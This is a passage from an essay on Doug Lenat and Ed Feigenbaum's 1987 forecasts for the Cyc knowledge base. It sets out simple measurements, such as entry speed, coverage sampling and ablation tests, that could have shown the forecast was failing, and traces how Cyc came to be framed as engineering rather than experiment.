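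Lenat also belongs on this list, because he doubted machine learning as firmly as he believed in Cyc. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum used the line "If only our neural net were big enough" to mock researchers who hoped for a simple route to intelligence. They also argued that most difficult tasks can't be divided among many processors. A million people looking for a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and its result determines which experiments come next.

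The argument about cancer holds for experiments, and it gives good reason to doubt that AI will speed up laboratory science as much as it has sped up mathematics. It fails for learning from text, because engineers now divide that work among thousands of processors. The neural networks of 1987 were tiny, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had excused the failures of AM and Eurisko by pointing to those programs' small size.

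They correctly made an exception for tasks with a fixed standard, such as beating every human at chess or recognising speech as fast as people talk, where they thought faster machines might be enough without much knowledge. Ten years later Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely through speed.

### Signals that could have corrected Cyc's forecast

Cyc's staff could have noticed that the forecast was failing long before 1994, with measurements that cost little.

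- **Speed of entry.** The plan required 5,000 concepts per person-year. By 1995 the average was about 1,000. A yearly count would have shown the shortfall within two or three years and moved the date accordingly.
- **New concepts per article.** A yearly count would have shown whether N was converging.
- **Coverage.** Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to need 20 to 50 per cent of common sense, so that a listener would usually recognise whatever concept a speaker chose. Somebody could have drawn 200 concepts at random from a fresh newspaper and looked them up in Cyc. If 60 were there, the coverage would be about 30 per cent, give or take 6 or 7 points.
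- **Checking time.** If a person takes five minutes to check a statement that the program has read, and eight to write one, reading raises output from 15,000 statements per person-year to 24,000 and no further. The crossover needed the checking time to fall towards zero, and staff could have timed it.
- **Ability against size.** The 1987 paper includes a small test. After reading that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened, a program should be able to say whether Wellington outlived Napoleon. With a few hundred such questions, the team could have tested Cyc, deleted a random half of its entries, and tested it again. If the score hardly changed, doubling the store would probably not have helped much either.

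The last measurement would have been the most useful because it tests whether a full store leads to general ability, a step the formula leaves out. Dendral's builders made this kind of measurement when they recorded how many structures remained after each new set of rules.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had asked for this kind of test. They wrote in 1987 that progress depends on experiments that can prove a hypothesis false, and that a program which can't surprise its builder may be a device for self-deception "masquerading as an experiment". By 1993, in a passage that Hanson quotes, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha were calling Cyc "not an experiment whose sole purpose is to test a hypothesis" but an engineering effort to build a shared resource. On that view, a missed date meant that the resource was late, and they had no particular reason to ask whether the hypothesis was wrong.
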